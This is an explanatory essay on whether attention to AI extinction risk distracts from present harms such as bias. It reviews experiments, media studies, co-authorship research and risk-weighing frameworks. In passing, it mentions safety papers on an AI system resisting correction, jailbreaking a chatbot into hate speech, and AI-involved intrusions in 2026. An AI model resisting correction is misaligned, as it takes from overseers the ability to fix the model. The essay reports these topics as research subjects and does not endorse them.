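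Some people who make the argument accept that extreme risks are real. A House of Lords committee said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, but catastrophe could not be ruled out, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take long-term risks seriously, but think extreme positions about superintelligence hinder effective governance.

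### The dilution argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, wants the work of preventing that to have a different name from the work of making banks' AI lend fairly. "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks," he told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks, also preferred precise terms and said that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

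The fear is partly political. If "AI safety" covers both content moderation and biological weapons, people who dislike the first may vote against both. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 piece in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the Biden administration's definition was too broad to carry out and made the subject polarising. When Google's Gemini drew America's founders as Black, critics could blame AI safety policy, although the US institute's staff mostly worked on catastrophic risks. The institute survived that year under a new name and a narrower remit, which fits this account but doesn't show that starting with a narrower remit would have protected it.

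Alondra Nelson, who led work on President Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejected the history behind the dilution argument, saying that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that the UK had tried to narrow it in 2023. But some people concerned with present harms don't want to campaign under a broad AI safety label either. In Tech Policy Press, Brian J. Chen warned that campaigners who did so might end up administering technical audits while companies kept extracting data and labour.

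Each side also suspects the other's motives. Bender has called warnings of extinction a distraction tactic, and Yudkowsky guessed that some bias researchers were broadening the word "safety" to stop work on extinction risk. Even if one of them is right about the other side's motives, that side's tactic may not be working.

### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's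 benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened. In the third study, they rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact. Reading headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument applied to individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. This table shows the change compared with the control group.

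| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February result, an increase, was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The only sign of distraction, a drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June study.

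These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. The experiments also only added headlines to what people already knew, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased lending that might have worried readers. The participants were also members of online survey panels who had just read five headlines, not legislators or funders who had been hearing from lobbyists for years.

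In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The June study partly repeated the earlier two, but no outside team seems to have replicated them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, still describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

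One message test suggests that social harms may attract public support rather than dilute it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public. Someone worried about losing a job may support AI regulation in general, but won't necessarily support spending on containing AI agents.

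### Newspapers, laws and budgets

News coverage of AI has not focused mainly on catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares coverage in six regions and finds that societal risks dominated, while existential risks had a share of at most 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that in the United States, misinformation appeared in 21.6% of the AI risk coverage in left-leaning outlets and 20.8% in right-leaning ones. These figures don't show how much space bias would have received if nobody had written about extinction.

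Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the distraction argument premise by premise. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies keep public discussion on future risks.
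- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

These effects are then supposed to distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for most of the steps in this argument. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and executives have dominated policy debates in many industries without talking about extinction. They accepted that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group was not entirely neutral.

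Their evidence on legislation is out of date. In January 2025 they could cite Biden's executive order and California's governor, who had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Trump has since revoked the order, and California has adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. But the state's rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect the same autumn, so attention to catastrophic risk did not prevent action on discrimination. The federal government's retreat on discrimination is poor evidence that catastrophic risk distracted it, because the same administration had cancelled the reporting rules for dangerous models. The change to the UK AI Security Institute's remit fits the displacement argument better, though ministers may have had other reasons for it.

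Evidence on money is the thinnest. In a 2018 article for the Future of Life Institute, Viktoriya Krakovna argued that funding was growing for both kinds of work and that they attracted different people. Someone who cares mainly about social justice would probably study algorithmic bias whether or not anyone was hiring for work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues likewise cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations in 2023. But growth doesn't rule out displacement. Suppose a foundation raises its AI budget from £10 million to £30 million and its spending on bias from £5 million to £8 million. Spending on bias has risen by 60%, but its share of the budget has fallen from 50% to 27%. Whether work on bias lost money depends on what the foundation would have done without the warnings of catastrophe. It might have spent £15 million on bias, or it might never have raised the budget.

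### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Researchers who study loss of control usually call their field AI safety, and those who study bias usually call theirs AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. Safety research was therefore not crowding ethics research out of these conferences, at least by total number of papers.

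They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If authors had picked partners at random from two groups of roughly equal size, the figure would have been about half.

The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as "mixed", meaning that their papers contained terms from both lists. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were in-group. These two figures produce exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration is safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or one with the other. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. But the "mixed" label is broad. It could apply to someone who wrote a paper on tricking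 a chatbot into hate speech, because "jailbreaking" is on the safety list and "hate speech" is on the ethics list.

Other measures show a smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 23.6% |
| Ethics and ethics | 15.0% |
| Safety and ethics | 16.9% |
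| Safety and ethics, if labels were random | 21.5% |

Pairs of researchers from different fields were less connected than chance would predict, but slightly better connected than pairs of ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link is fragile. When the field labels were randomly shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields.

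In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety researchers study by reviewing 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, that they had found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, a problem for any classifier. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its association with extinction suggests. Their search method partly explains the result. It included every form of the word "robust", which is common in papers about noisy data, and left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extreme risks.

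Neither study measures displacement. Two groups that seldom write papers together may draw on different funds and never compete. Their separation could still affect policy, because a government that consults only one group will hear about only some of the harms.

### A certain small harm and an unlikely grave one

Suppose biased hiring software is certain to reject a million people unfairly this year, and there is a 0.1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will seriously injure 10 million. All the numbers in this comparison are invented. The expected number of injuries is

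0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000.

The choice is therefore between a million rejections and 10,000 expected injuries, and the ranking depends on whether one injury is worse than 100 rejections. If *w* is the number of rejections that are as bad as one injury, and *p* is the probability of the attack, the attack ranks higher when

p × 10,000,000 × w > 1,000,000, or p × w > 0.1.

The table gives the expected harm from the attack in units of one unfair rejection. The hiring software's total is always 1 million.

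| Probability of the attack | One injury = 50 rejections | One injury = 200 rejections | One injury = 1,000 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 2 million | 10 million |
| 1% | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |

If the attack has a 0.1% chance of happening, someone who considers an injury as bad as 50 rejections should worry more about the hiring software, while someone who considers it as bad as 200 should worry more about the attack, even if they agree on every fact. If the first person came to believe the chance was 1%, both would rank the attack first. More research could help estimate the probability, but no experiment can establish how many rejections are as bad as an injury.

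Experts don't agree on an order either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 risks. Only 26.8% chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected if the choices had been random. The centralisation of power followed at 23.5%, then disinformation at 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6% each. The experts' leading concerns included both social harms and extreme risks.

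Anyone who ranks harms in a single framework has to choose values for *w*, whether or not they state them. A regulator that assigns nine of its ten testers to cyberattacks has made a judgement about bias, even if it never writes that judgement down. The alternative is to list the harms without ranking them, as the International AI Safety Report does, and leave the choice to whoever controls the budget. Separate frameworks don't remove the problem, because a legislature still has to decide how much money each one gets.

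Spending money on the smaller harm can sometimes do more good. In the middle cell of the table, the attack's expected harm is twice that of the hiring software. But if £1 million would either prevent 10% of the unfair rejections or reduce the probability of the attack by 1% of its current value, spending it on the hiring software would prevent 100,000 units of harm, compared with 20,000 for the attack. Some people would reject the calculation, for instance because they think society should help its worst-off members first.

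### Proposals for ending the split

The dispute predates ChatGPT. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two communities of researchers, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and bias, the other on less certain problems such as superhuman AI. They argued that the two needed each other. Policies and collaborations that begin with today's systems could shape how society handles much more powerful ones, and people dealing with today's harms could use the other group's forecasting. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms could themselves make an existential catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh later made a similar argument.

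Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem, because they combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Today's hiring software, for example, could entrench inequality for decades. The Claude intrusions of 2026 are also hard to label, because they involved existing models and did limited damage but bear on a risk that people usually call long-term.

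Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels cause misunderstandings. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. The real disagreement was whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to state such assumptions openly and to find out what those with other priorities actually believe. This might end some quarrels, but it would not settle the disagreement over *w*.

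Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed using a matrix from corporate risk management that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, human extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while discrimination has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to somebody else, or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company already manages short- and long-term risks together when it prevents spills this year while preparing for the end of its business model.

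A matrix lets each side show which risks it would place differently and why. It can't settle whether a certain small harm outranks an unlikely grave one unless somebody decides how to weigh likelihood against severity. Sætra and Danaher also expected some critics to refuse to use one. People who see talk of extinction as a bid for power are unlikely to fill in a matrix with its proponents, because in their view including extinction at all gives it undeserved standing.

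The main reply to these proposals is that considering the risks together doesn't make the work of addressing them similar. Albergotti compares a single body for all AI harms to an American workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. A case about biased hiring needs employment lawyers, evidence from many applications and the power to order compensation, while one about a pathogen needs biologists, secret tests and the power to stop a release. Sætra and Danaher accept that different risks need different treatment and ask only that somebody also look at them together.

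Roytburg and Miller want closer co-operation, including joint conferences and tests that require a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time. They also suggest that bias auditors use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings. Both fields could use these tools even if different regulators enforced the results. A combined test would have to report its two scores separately, though, or a good result on misuse could hide a bad one on fairness.

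*Bridging the gap* proposes a more modest solution, an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, a civil rights group could support a law giving independent auditors access to advanced models because it wants to find discrimination, and a safety group could support the same law because it wants to find dangerous capabilities. Neither would have to accept the other's view of the future, but they would still have to negotiate what the auditors should test first.
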